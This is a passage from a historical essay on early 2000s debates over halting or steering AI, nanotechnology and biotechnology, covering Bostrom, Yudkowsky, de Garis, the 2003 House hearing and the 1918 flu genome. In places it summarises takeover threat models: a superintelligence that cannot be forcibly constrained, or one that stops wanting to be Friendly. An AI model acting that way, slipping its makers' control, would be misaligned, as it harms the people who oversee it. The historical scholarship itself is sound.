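More did not seek a narrow ban. He thought people had paid less attention to runaway AI than to nanotechnology, perhaps because AI seemed to get further away with every step towards it, and he wanted more work on ways to limit an independent superintelligence. He mainly recommended that people absorb each advance as it came, through implants and other close connections, so that machines never became a separate, rival species. Kurzweil expected much the same. Vinge had also hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he came to doubt it. He thought enhancing a few individuals could create "a rather sinister elite", and that humans had evolved over millions of years to compete with one another, a tendency that a mind designed from scratch might lack.

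Nobody in 2000 or 2001 proposed a rule for AI as clear as the guideline on replicators. But even Vinge, who held that competition made the singularity inevitable, thought that human beings would set it in motion and were free to choose the conditions in which it began. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and admitted that people might not know which push was the right one.

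## Steering instead of stopping: early AI safety proposals, 2000–2008

Over the next few years two younger writers worked out how people might choose those starting conditions, as Vinge had suggested. Nick Bostrom was a Swedish philosopher who taught at Yale and later at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was a self-taught American AI theorist. Both expected machines to become far more intelligent than people and doubted that a ban would hold, so they looked for ways to influence the order in which technologies arrive and the goals a superhuman machine would have.

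### Why a ban would leak

Bostrom started with a view of progress much like Kurzweil's. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) wrote that technology seemed to be growing exponentially, with scientific knowledge doubling every 10 to 20 years. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) asked which dangers this growth might bring. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. His examples included engineered viruses, self-replicating nanobots and a badly programmed superintelligence that might turn the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25 percent, though he called this a subjective opinion.

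Under the second half of the definition, a permanent halt to technology is also an existential disaster. Bostrom used the word "crunch" for a future in which people survive but never develop much further, and he listed a world government that froze progress as one possible cause. A permanent and general version of Joy's relinquishment could therefore be a catastrophe of the kind Joy wanted to avoid. This conclusion depends on Bostrom's value judgment, which Joy did not share, that humanity's potential included becoming something far beyond human.

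Bostrom also had a practical objection to bans, which does not depend on that judgment. He considered it "probably impossible" to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world had many independent powers and limited surveillance, and some technologies needed neither rare materials nor large factories, so no ban on them could be fully enforced. He conceded that an imperfectly enforced ban is sometimes good enough, since the ozone layer can still recover if a few smugglers evade a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. But a single release of a nanobot that copies itself in the wild could be fatal. His case against relinquishment therefore applies only where some group will evade the ban and one evasion is enough to cause disaster.

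### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom recommended differential technological development instead of a ban. This meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biotechnology, governments would pay for vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as they could. In nanotechnology, defences should be in place before many independent powers acquired the means of attack. Bostrom worried that the means of attack would naturally come first, since a destructive nanobot seemed considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against one.

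For example, suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and a complete defence against it in 24, and each unprotected year carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all four years is 0.95 to the fourth power, or 81.5 percent, so the risk of catastrophe is 18.5 percent.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Unprotected years | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
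| No intervention | Year 20 | Year 24 | 4 | 18.5% |
| Delay the whole field by ten years | Year 30 | Year 34 | 4 | 18.5% |
| Delay only the danger by two years | Year 22 | Year 24 | 2 | 9.8% |
| Also speed up the defence by two years | Year 22 | Year 22 | 0 | 0% |

A ten-year moratorium on the whole field only postpones the risk, while moving each date by two years removes it. This doesn't require anyone to stop anything permanently, and it helps even if it only partly works.

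The calculation assumes that people can move one date without moving the other. If vaccine research also helps attackers learn how to make diseases, speeding up the defence by a year may bring the danger a year closer too, leaving the gap at four years. Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it first. The entanglement that Kurzweil and von Neumann had described is therefore a problem for steering as well as for bans.

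Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the time between the arrival of dangerous nanotechnology and the development of defenses against it. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. If superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 30 percent, and a successful superintelligence removes the nanotechnology risk, then developing superintelligence first gives a total risk of 20 percent. Developing nanotechnology first gives a total risk of 44 percent, because humanity must survive both, and the chance of that is 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8).

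But these numbers leave out the effect of haste. If rushing to be first raised the risk from superintelligence above 44 percent, nanotechnology should come first. *Differential technological development: some early thinking*, a later attempt to model this kind of trade-off, found that faster AI could easily reduce the total risk of extreme catastrophes, but that the result reversed with other values for some parameters that are very hard to estimate. The principle of steering is sound, but it was not enough to determine whether AI development should be sped up or slowed down.

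### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, first circulated in 2007, Bostrom (2009) made a bolder claim about the long run, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It states that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. He argued that funding decisions can change when a capability arrives, but that as instruments and general understanding improve, even a neglected technology comes to need only a tiny effort to develop.

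Bostrom pointed out two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even though other research continued. A lasting ban on one technology would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore cannot prove that such bans fail, because anyone who accepts it has already assumed that they do.

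It is also weaker than the inevitability thesis in ways that matter for policy. It sets no dates, so it is compatible with a delay of a century, and it does not imply that anyone will use a capability once it exists. Bostrom also allowed that history could have gone very differently, perhaps with no Industrial Revolution. In 2002 he had already remarked that progress "may not be as inevitable as it appears to us".

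### Yudkowsky's change of aim

Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the Singularity. In November 1996, when he was 17, he announced a web page called "Staring Into The Singularity" on a mailing list. He wrote that it included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*).

By 2000 Yudkowsky also had a strategic reason to hurry AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) guessed that at the current pace nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone, so he wanted programmers to finish a self-improving AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005. This was an early form of the strategy for which Bostrom later published the name "differential technological development", though nearly all the effort went into speeding up AI rather than slowing nanotechnology.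 The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000 to carry out such work. When a member of a mailing list asked that September whether the institute meant to do research or exercise a belief system, Yudkowsky answered, "We're here to build the superintelligence."

He also planned for governments that might try to stop it. The project would keep copies of its work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. Under a complete ban, programmers could submit code anonymously and the project might "need to go underground".

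*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) partly explains why a young man so worried about extinction wanted to build superintelligence so quickly. Yudkowsky recalled that he had once been sure a superintelligent machine would be super-ethical, and that its ethics would take the form of kindness and love. In the version he revised in April 2001, he still thought the machine would probably be super-ethical, but he marked the belief about kindness and love as "unknown". He now thought there might be no objective morality for a machine to discover, in which case a good outcome would depend on what people built into it. He wrote that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated".

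He changed his view because he noticed that he was relying on an assumption about minds unlike any he had met, not because of an experiment or accident. He had not given up the old view completely. The same document suggests that a singularity certain to exterminate humanity might still be a goal for everyone to share, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

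Two months later, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out how to design a machine that would benefit people and not harm them. He argued that human selfishness and resentment came from evolution, so an AI would not rebel just because a person in its position would. But designers could not assume it would have human kindness either, and would have to create benevolence deliberately. As a precaution, he also assumed that nobody could forcibly constrain a machine much more intelligent than its makers. Vinge had objected to confinement for similar reasons. Yudkowsky concluded that the machine itself must want to be benevolent, because "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," and that it must keep wanting this even while rewriting its own design.

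This explains why Yudkowsky did not propose an AI version of the Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology. An inspector can check whether a replicator encrypts its instructions, as the guidelines recommended, but cannot tell from a list of design features whether programmers have understood the problem. Yudkowsky compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring modular code, meaning code in well-separated parts. Programmers who did not grasp the idea would write code that only looked modular. He also thought legislators would choose unbreakable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because such rules sound reassuring.

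His alternative to regulation and relinquishment was "selective support", in which people would pick the technology they like and try to accelerate it. Every extra supporter would help, even without enough political power to pass a law. This is only half of Bostrom's proposal, which also included slowing dangerous technology.

Over the next few years Yudkowsky became much more worried about AI developers, including those on his own side. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared in 2008 in a book that Bostrom co-edited. A draft (Yudkowsky 2006) opened with the warning that the greatest danger of AI was that people would decide too early that they understood it. By 2008 he was hearing the competition argument from developers who wanted to go ahead without solving even the basic problems of Friendliness. If they delayed, they said, someone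 else would get there first. He answered that nature sets the difficulty of a problem and that developers could not negotiate it down.

The Singularity Institute also changed how it described its work. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later summary by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute still hoped for a benevolent superintelligence, but it no longer treated speed as the way to get one.

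### Parting from Kurzweil

The 2008 chapter also explains why Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on Kurzweil's curves. He compared machine intelligence to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. For weeks the team added layers at a human pace and nothing dramatic happened. The reaction could sustain itself only when each neutron produced, on average, at least one more. At an average of 1.0006 the reaction doubled every two minutes, while at 0.9994 it would have died away.

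Yudkowsky thought an AI might cross a similar threshold once each improvement it made to itself led to at least one more of similar size. Years of slow or irregular research could come before the threshold, just as years of physics came before the reactor. Progress after the threshold would depend on how fast the machine worked, so it could not be predicted from the pace of the earlier research. This is Good's intelligence explosion with a clearer account of when it starts. Fermi could measure how his neutrons multiplied, but nobody knew how to measure the corresponding number for an AI, a gap that Good's account shared.

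The two men also disagreed about hardware. Kurzweil used the price of computing to predict when human-level AI would arrive, while Yudkowsky regarded AI mainly as a software problem. In 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted his supporters to keep Moore's law going, but in 2008 he wrote that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI by brute force without understanding it, and does not obviously help to make it Friendly.

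Yudkowsky later listed his differences with Kurzweil in a Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He did not expect the first superhuman minds to come from people merging with machines, and he thought it strange to extend a graph of human progress past the point where something more intelligent than humans takes over the work. He also did not think the outcome would be good by default. Kurzweil was counting on the merger to keep the future human. Without it, nothing about accelerating progress protects people, because a machine can improve rapidly while pursuing a goal that has no place for them.

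Yudkowsky's theory also changes the argument about whether AI can be stopped. If the decisive step is an insight rather than a level of computing power, no trend guarantees that it will happen by a particular date, or at all. But regulators would have more trouble anticipating it, because a small group might take the step without the support of a large industry.

In the same chapter he classified strategies by how many people must cooperate. Speeding up a desirable technology takes only a local effort. Slowing a dangerous one takes a majority and perhaps decades of campaigning, while relinquishing it requires everyone to cooperate, which he considered impossible. Like Bostrom, he advised people to consider how much they could realistically speed up or slow down each technology, and then which they would prefer to have first.

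He was less hopeful than Bostrom about building defences first. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine, and nothing can shield a city from a nuclear explosion. If attack usually needs simpler technology than defence, steering may at best only shorten the unprotected period.

### War as the unavoidable outcome

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who had tried to build artificial brains in Japan and Belgium, expected people to go to war over advanced AI rather than agree about it or steer it successfully. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that in the twenty-first century people would be able to build "artilects", artificial intellects trillions of times as capable as a human brain. "Cosmists" would regard building them as humanity's highest purpose, while "Terrans" would refuse to accept any risk that the machines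 might exterminate humanity. Each side would believe that the stakes outweighed any number of individual lives, and their war, fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, would kill billions. He thought the Terrans would strike first, because they would have to attack before the machines became too powerful. De Garis counted himself a Cosmist, though the prospect frightened him.

De Garis asked his lecture audiences which side they would take and reported that they split fairly evenly. That is some evidence that the disagreement is real, but raising a hand in a lecture hall doesn't show that someone would kill for their answer. Another difficulty is that if people gradually merge with machines, as Kurzweil expected, most might end up between the two camps. De Garis thought Terrans would see heavily enhanced people as just another kind of artilect, which is possible but makes the two sides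 much harder to define.

The forecast also fits badly with the claim that nobody can stop AI. The Terrans would have a reason to fight only if they believed that force could stop the builders. If force could, a credible threat or an inspected treaty might also work, with fewer deaths, and both sides would have a strong reason to look for such an alternative because the war could kill billions. In 2002 Bostrom had considered a similar conflict, in which some countries refused to restrict an advanced nanotechnology that threatened everyone. He thought other states should first try persuasion and pressure, and use force only as a last resort. De Garis, by contrast, assumed that diplomacy would fail.

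### The Singularity Summits

In May 2006 the Singularity Institute and a cognitive science programme at Stanford held the first Singularity Summit at the university, where Joy had defended relinquishment six years earlier. Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, helped pay for it. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Drexler, More and Hofstadter spoke.

The sharpest dissent came from Bill McKibben, an environmental writer whose book *Enough* had argued against re-engineering human beings. He told the audience that people were good enough already. Most of the other speakers discussed how soon superhuman intelligence would arrive and how to make it safe, but McKibben questioned whether anyone should want it, which better forecasts and designs could not settle.

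At the second summit, in San Francisco in September 2007, Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas that speakers called the "singularity": Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's horizon beyond which people cannot predict, and Good's intelligence explosion. In their strong forms, these ideas conflict. For example, if nobody can foresee what happens after superhuman intelligence, nobody can extend a smooth curve of technological progress past that point. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another speaker, expected a long period of change rather than a single event.

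The summits put critics and believers on the same stage, but the Singularity Institute, which hosted them and chose the programme, had its own position in the dispute. McKibben was nearly as isolated in 2006 as Joy had been in 2000. Audiences could hear several theories of how superhuman machines would arrive, but only a brief case for not building them.

### Was the premise argued or assumed?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave reasons for doubting that a ban would work. Yudkowsky distinguished technologies that matter only when many people use them, such as cloning, from "catalytic" ones such as AI, which might change everything the first time anyone succeeds. He thought public opposition could keep cloning rare, but a ban on AI would have to stop every country, every faction and eventually "a lone hacker in a basement", because computers would keep getting cheaper. He accused Joy of writing "we"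 as if humanity could decide as one person, and asked anyone who thought it could to try abolishing nuclear weapons first.

This is a good argument against a ban that must be universal, perfect and permanent, but a much weaker one against a temporary or partial ban. The two men's own writings contain evidence that such a ban could work. Bostrom thought a coalition could restrict nanotechnology "temporarily but effectively" while it built defences. Yudkowsky conceded that a political movement strong enough to ban AI would slow it considerably, though he feared that hardware would keep improving in the meantime and that the work would pass to less careful groups. But in 2000 he had worried that chip factories were becoming more expensive and that falling demand could end Moore's law. If the growth of computing depended on a few costly factories, governments could have tried to slow it by putting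 pressure on them.

Yudkowsky came closest to a quantitative argument in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, an April 2001 mailing-list message in which he compared two policies. The first accepted a 20 percent existential risk. The second had a 1 percent chance of removing all risk and a 99 percent chance of leaving a 60 percent risk, which is clearly worse because the total risk is 59.4 percent. He thought Joy would choose the second anyway, out of an emotional intolerance of such risks.

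The result depends on the 1 percent, for which he offered no evidence. With his other numbers unchanged, relinquishment is the better policy if its chance of success exceeds two in three. If a failed ban would leave a risk of 30 percent instead of 60, a chance above one in three is enough. Joy had not estimated these probabilities either. But neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky tested his doubts against cases that might have challenged them, such as Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons or the stalled growth of nuclear power.

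Yudkowsky wrote in the *Principles* that his hostility to suppressing technology had grown out of libertarian science fiction and its admiration for engineers. He added that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument" and gave several arguments, including that a ban would leave the field to rogue states and that regulating one technology would encourage politicians to regulate the rest. He had opposed a ban before he began to worry about AI, and he still opposed one after dropping his first reason. In 2000 his reason was that superintelligence should come quickly, and in 2001 it was that legislators would misunderstand Friendliness. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early. Neither man had to give up anything he valued to conclude that a ban was hopeless, which is a reason to examine their conclusion more strictly than they did. Yudkowsky eventually abandoned it and called for an international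 halt.

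## Inevitability before Congress and the public, 2002–2007

While Bostrom and Yudkowsky were working out how to steer technology, the United States government was deciding how much to spend on speeding it up. In December 2001 it sponsored a workshop on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. In *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which presented the results, Roco and Bainbridge (2002) wrote that "concentrated efforts" could unify these fields in the early decades of the century and tremendously improve human abilities and productivity. They thought many of the workshop's visions, including direct links between brains and machines, might be achievable in about twenty years.

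That timetable resembles Kurzweil's, but Roco and Bainbridge said the improvements depended on concentrated effort, which largely meant government funding. An official who wants a research budget has reason to say both that a technology is near and that it won't arrive without money. A month after publication, CNET reported that some critics doubted the promises could ever come true, while others worried that supersmart robots or modified organisms would do more harm than good.

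### The hearing of 9 April 2003

Early in 2003 members of Congress introduced a bill to coordinate and expand federal research on nanotechnology. The House Committee on Science called four witnesses to discuss the technology's social consequences. The background paper for the hearing, printed in the committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), credits Joy's article with energising the debate but adds that many experts had dismissed his predictions as science fiction. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarms of predatory nanorobots, had since brought similar fears to a wider public. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said he did not fear gray goo but did worry that the debate could turn into it.

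Kurzweil testified first and wrote that "a myriad of nanoscale technologies are inevitable". By his measurements, electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension. At that rate, he said, most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s.

The rate does not support such a broad conclusion. It shrinks parts by a factor of about 31 over twenty years. By one definition Kurzweil mentioned, nanotechnology means features below 100 nanometres, so only devices with features of about 3 micrometres or less in 2003 would qualify by 2023. Computer chips already had features that small, but a part one millimetre across would take more than fifty years to shrink below 100 nanometres.

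Kurzweil also repeated his arguments from 2000 that nanotechnology was too dispersed to give up and that a broad ban would drive it underground, and he added that stopping it would take a totalitarian government. He pointed out that after the Great Depression the economy had returned to the path it would have followed without it. That suggests growth can recover from an accident, but it is weak evidence about a policy that deliberately targets one field.

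In the same testimony, Kurzweil gave the committee good evidence that people can hold a technology back. He complained that regulation slowed medical innovation at every step, and that one patient's death in a gene therapy trial had temporarily halted all gene therapy research. He thought this was a bad way to balance risks, and he may have been right. But if one death could lead to such a halt, governments had more control over the pace of research than he acknowledged.

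Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, based her argument on rivalry between countries. She spoke of "a vast international economic and military momentum" towards complete control over the structure of matter, and said the advance looked inexorable to her. If law-abiding countries delayed, she said, others would take the lead. The last figure she had seen for Chinese spending was the equivalent of $300 million, and scientists cost much less to employ there.

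Peterson also argued for hurrying. A project to develop molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products atom by atom, would have to be large if it began in 2003, so other countries could monitor it fairly easily. As tools improved around the world, groups in less visible places would be able to do the same work. She concluded that the safest course might be a fast, well-funded project that everyone could watch, with arms control alongside it. She estimated that such a project would take 10 to 15 years to succeed.

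This reasoning supports Joy's position at least as much as Peterson's. If early projects have to be large and visible, a ban is easiest to verify early. Peterson also conceded that disagreement about whether molecular manufacturing was feasible was blocking both the decision to pursue it and the funding. When a product was more than a few years from market, she said, Silicon Valley investors told people to "go get a grant". If nobody would develop molecular manufacturing without a government grant, it was not inevitable, at least not yet.

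Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, thought the talk of nanorobots distracted from a more immediate problem. Sunscreens already contained nanoscale particles, and nobody knew whether they were harmful. She feared that nanotechnology would go from "wow" to "yuck" to bankruptcy, as she thought genetically modified food had. She guessed that less than 1 percent of federal nanotechnology money went to studying the technology's effects on society and the environment, and wanted Congress to set aside 5 percent for it.

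### Winner against the word "inevitable"

Langdon Winner, whose *Autonomous Technology* had studied the feeling that technology is out of control, objected to how promoters used the word "inevitable". He told the committee that the people with most to gain from a new technology speak first and loudest, and often try "a clever ploy", announcing that nobody can significantly change what is coming. He argued that citizens who hear of the plans later seem to have no legitimate part in the decision, since only a fool would make suggestions about something inevitable. He quoted the motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science Finds—Industry Applies—Man Conforms."

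Winner's explanation of why promoters might call new technology inevitable doesn't show that they are wrong, since people can have selfish reasons for saying something true. His historical cases, nuclear power and genetically modified food, are better evidence. Brown and Duguid had also used them. Winner blamed the collapse of support for nuclear power on planners who had avoided discussing costs, safety and waste in public, and he added that Zambia had turned down modified corn even as famine aid. Kurzweil also brought up Zambia, to show the harm that activists could do. They disagreed about whether the refusal was wise, but neither doubted that Zambia had managed to refuse.

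These cases depend on buyers or neighbours who can say no. An army can adopt a new weapon without the public buying it, so these cases are less useful against Peterson's military argument.

Winner proposed that Congress set up small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries. They would read documents, hear experts and write reports on questions such as whether military nanotechnology would make people safer. He did not want to leave this to professional ethicists, who he said grew too close to the scientists they studied and rarely said no. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, objected that panels would give a platform to "the very nuts" who had caused trouble in Europe. Kurzweil replied that a panel and a lot of public discussion might be better than Europe's complete breakdown over genetically modified food.

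### "How many years?"

Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, turned the discussion to AI. He called intelligence the most explosive thing in the universe because it had produced the hydrogen bomb. He said that less than ten years had passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions and the need for a system to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He described the Iraq war, then under way, as a technology control project, and so thought it odd to call controlling science a foolish idea.

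He then asked each witness how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any known human's. He advised them to choose a number large enough that nobody would hold them to it.

- Kurzweil said 26 years, which gives 2029, the date he had already set for machines to pass the Turing test.
- Colvin said 45 years, which gives 2048.
- Winner said, "Actually, I hope never."
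- Peterson said 25 to 30 years and expressed surprise that anyone had raised the question in Congress.

Nobody asked for the reasoning behind these numbers. Colvin's is perhaps the most interesting. She doubted that self-replicating machines could work and thought forecasts so far ahead were unreliable, but she too gave a date within the lifetime of many people in the room.

Winner was the only witness to question whether anyone should build such an intelligence. He thought the public would be profoundly distressed to learn that researchers were working towards a successor to the human species, and asked why taxpayers should fund it. Kurzweil answered that people with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains, and that the technology would enhance the human species rather than replace it. When Sherman later returned to what counts as human, Winner pointed out that most of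 the six billion people alive had no part in these projects and might want a say. Kurzweil's answer does not address that objection, because people might reasonably want a say in being enhanced too.

David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, asked why anyone expected to build a tiny self-replicating machine when nobody had built a large one. Kurzweil pointed to living cells, but admitted that artificial equivalents were five to ten generations of technology away. He said each generation now took two to four years, but would take only one or two in ten years' time. If each generation took the middle of his estimated range, self-replicating nanotechnology would arrive between about 2015 and 2023. Peterson added that building with individual atoms has one advantage, because each atom is either in the right place or not, while the parts of large machines are never perfect.

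### What became law

On 1 May the committee approved the bill with an amendment by Sherman. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003), the amendment clarified that research on societal and ethical concerns would cover the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence". Sherman also proposed reserving 5 percent of the research budget for such questions, as Colvin had asked, but the committee voted that down.

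The House passed the bill six days later by 405 votes to 19, according to SpaceRef's *Presidents Signs Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). Winner posted the bill's wording, which now included his citizens' panels, on his blog Technopolis in *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (2003). He began his report to NetFuture (2003), a newsletter that carried his column, with "Well, much to everybody's surprise". President George W. Bush signed the final version of the bill on 3 December. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, and a 5 percent share would have been about $184 million.

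In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (U.S. Congress, 2003), Sherman's phrase became "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". This was remarkable language for a law at the time, but it had little force. Officials had to ensure that such concerns "are considered", but gained no power to stop or delay anything. The clause also covered only the use of nanotechnology in developing AI, so officials had no general duty to consider advances in software. Their duties in the same list included securing American leadership in nanotechnology and speeding up its use by industry.

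Congress also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The study was to cover self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and AI. Kurzweil and Peterson had discussed most of these topics in their testimony. Peterson also got a version of the feasibility review she had requested, although Congress asked about "molecular self-assembly", a broader term that includes molecules arranging themselves in ordinary chemistry.

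The council's review, *A Matter of Size*, appeared in 2006, after its June 2005 deadline. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what manufacturing with molecular machines would achieve, and favoured funding researchers who could demonstrate something by experiment. On responsible development, it mainly recommended more research into the effects of nanomaterials on health, safety and the environment. Colvin's concerns had therefore prevailed over Sherman's. Such research was a sensible use of money in 2006, when people were already putting nanoparticles on their skin. But the AI clause led to no standard or rule for AI.

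The Act called for citizens' panels only "as appropriate", which left the decision to officials, but some panels did meet. The most ambitious was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, run by university researchers with federal funding. About 70 people at six sites discussed the use of converging technologies to enhance human beings, the subject of the 2002 report. They could only advise, and they met more than four years after Congress had approved the spending, whereas Winner had wanted the public to take part before the main choices were made.

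### The case that technology can be governed

Two books argued that societies can control what they develop. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama warned that biotechnology might change human nature and so weaken the basis of equal rights. He wanted governments to ban the cloning of babies and set up new agencies to decide which other uses of biotechnology to allow. He thought the belief that technology cannot be stopped could become self-fulfilling, and he listed technologies that governments already controlled, including nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles, chemical and biological weapons, mind-altering drugs and the trade in human organs. Researchers had also accepted strict rules on experiments with human subjects.

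The nuclear example is stronger than it may look. Treaties and pressure had not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, but it was much slower than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Eight countries had them by 2002.

Fukuyama answered the objection that some people will evade any ban by pointing out that people still commit murder in countries that forbid it, and nobody concludes that the law is useless. This argument works well for his own subject, because if one clinic breaks a ban on altering embryos, a few children are affected and the ban still protects the rest. It works badly for an engineered plague, where one violation may be enough to cause a catastrophe, as Bostrom had argued about nanobots. Whether it works for AI depends largely on whether the first superhuman machine would quickly become too powerful for anyone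 to correct, as Yudkowsky expected. Fukuyama did not apply his argument to AI in this way. He gave personal computers and the internet as examples of technologies that had seemed benign and therefore attracted little regulation.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock took the opposite side in *Redesigning Humans: Our Inevitable Genetic Future* (2002). He argued that the means to alter embryos would come out of ordinary medical research on fertility and genetic disease, which nobody wanted to stop, and that rich parents would travel to avoid a national ban. His argument is much the same as Kurzweil's about entanglement and has the same weakness, because altering an embryo is a step beyond the research that a law can forbid.

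Bill McKibben, in *Enough* (2003), went further than Fukuyama and asked people to give up some technologies because they already had enough. He accepted gene therapy for sick patients but rejected genetic changes that children would inherit, because he thought parents who designed a child would take away its freedom to shape its own life. He gave three examples of societies that had turned away from a technology. Ming China ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s. Japan largely gave up firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603. The Amish still decide together which machines to accept.

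Japan is the most striking case, since guns had helped decide its civil wars. But the shoguns had won those wars, controlled the gunsmiths and kept most foreigners out, so they had little need for better weapons and no rival at home who could build them. They never got rid of guns completely. The arrangement lasted about two and a half centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and Japan could not match them. China also met stronger foreign navies in the nineteenth century. The two cases show that people do not always adopt a useful technology, but they also illustrate Peterson's point about countries that hold back alone.

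At the 2003 hearing, Kurzweil answered McKibben on moral grounds, saying that a call to stop at "enough" ignores the extensive suffering that further progress could relieve. This is a serious objection to a general halt, but it has less force against McKibben's narrower rule on inherited changes, which leaves doctors free to treat people who are already ill.

At the end of the hearing, Wu said Congress had to draw lines somewhere between two extremes. One was the nuclear test ban, an agreement not to run certain experiments, which he thought had done some good. The other was the Church's treatment of Galileo. He said Congress had recently drawn different lines for stem cell research and for human cloning. Kurzweil agreed and named two things he would rule out: funding work to make common cold and flu germs more destructive, and putting the genomes of the most dangerous pathogens on the internet.

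### Joy and Kurzweil agree

Two and a half years later, scientists did something very close to the second. In October 2005, two teams announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918. The government published its full genome in GenBank, a public database. In KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005), Kurzweil called publishing the genome extremely dangerous and asked for it to be removed immediately.

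Joy then wrote a *New York Times* article with him, *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005). In a passage that Boing Boing (2005) reprinted, they called the publication "extremely foolish" and the genome essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought the genome more dangerous than the plans for an atomic bomb, partly because using it would not require rare materials such as plutonium. The article applied Joy's 2000 argument about knowledge-enabled mass destruction to a real case. They suggested that scientists publish particular findings about the virus and share the complete sequence only with researchers who met security requirements.

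They also proposed that scientific organisations reach international agreements to limit such publications, and that governments fund "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses, natural or artificial. The Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* quotes both proposals.

The article shows that both men believed small groups might soon be able to cause enormous harm, that some knowledge was too dangerous to publish, and that defence needed far more money. They had previously differed over how much to give up. In the article, Joy accepted a narrow restriction that let influenza research continue, and Kurzweil accepted limits on the spread of knowledge as well as on devices.

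Kurzweil's position was a little awkward, because he had also told Congress that programmers had controlled computer viruses because the necessary knowledge was widely available, and that restricting that knowledge would have made the problem worse. The two views can be reconciled, since programmers can send a repair to millions of computers within days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and produce. Publishing the details of a biological threat therefore gives an attacker a longer head start.

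Many scientists disagreed with the article. A federal advisory board on biosecurity had reviewed the research before publication and supported its release, judging that knowing what had made the virus so deadly would help others prepare for the next pandemic. Kurzweil and Joy's plan for controlled access might have kept much of that benefit, although it would have excluded some researchers who could have contributed. The bigger problem was that the plan came too late. Scientists had been publishing the virus's genes one at a time since the late 1990s, and most were already public. The sequence stayed in GenBank. Even a narrow restriction would have had to be in place before the last genes were published, and nobody had made one by then.

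### Joy's turn to steering

By then Joy had left Sun and joined Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm, which in 2006 set up a $200 million fund for companies working on pandemics and biological defence. He had earlier argued that shields could not work in time, but he was now helping to pay for them. In a talk at the TED conference that February he said, "We can't pick the future, but we can steer the future." He explained that investment against pandemic flu might not stop an outbreak but made the worst outcomes less likely. This approach is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, though Joy still thought more technology alone could not solve the problem, because a few people would abuse any unlimited power that became widely available.

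He now looked to law and markets as well. He wanted scientists and business people to be personally accountable for the consequences of their work, and developers to insure against the catastrophes they might cause. If a laboratory has, say, a one in 100,000 chance each year of releasing a disease that would do $1 trillion of damage, a fair premium is $10 million a year. At that price, many risky projects would stop without a ban, and the rest would have a reason to become safer.

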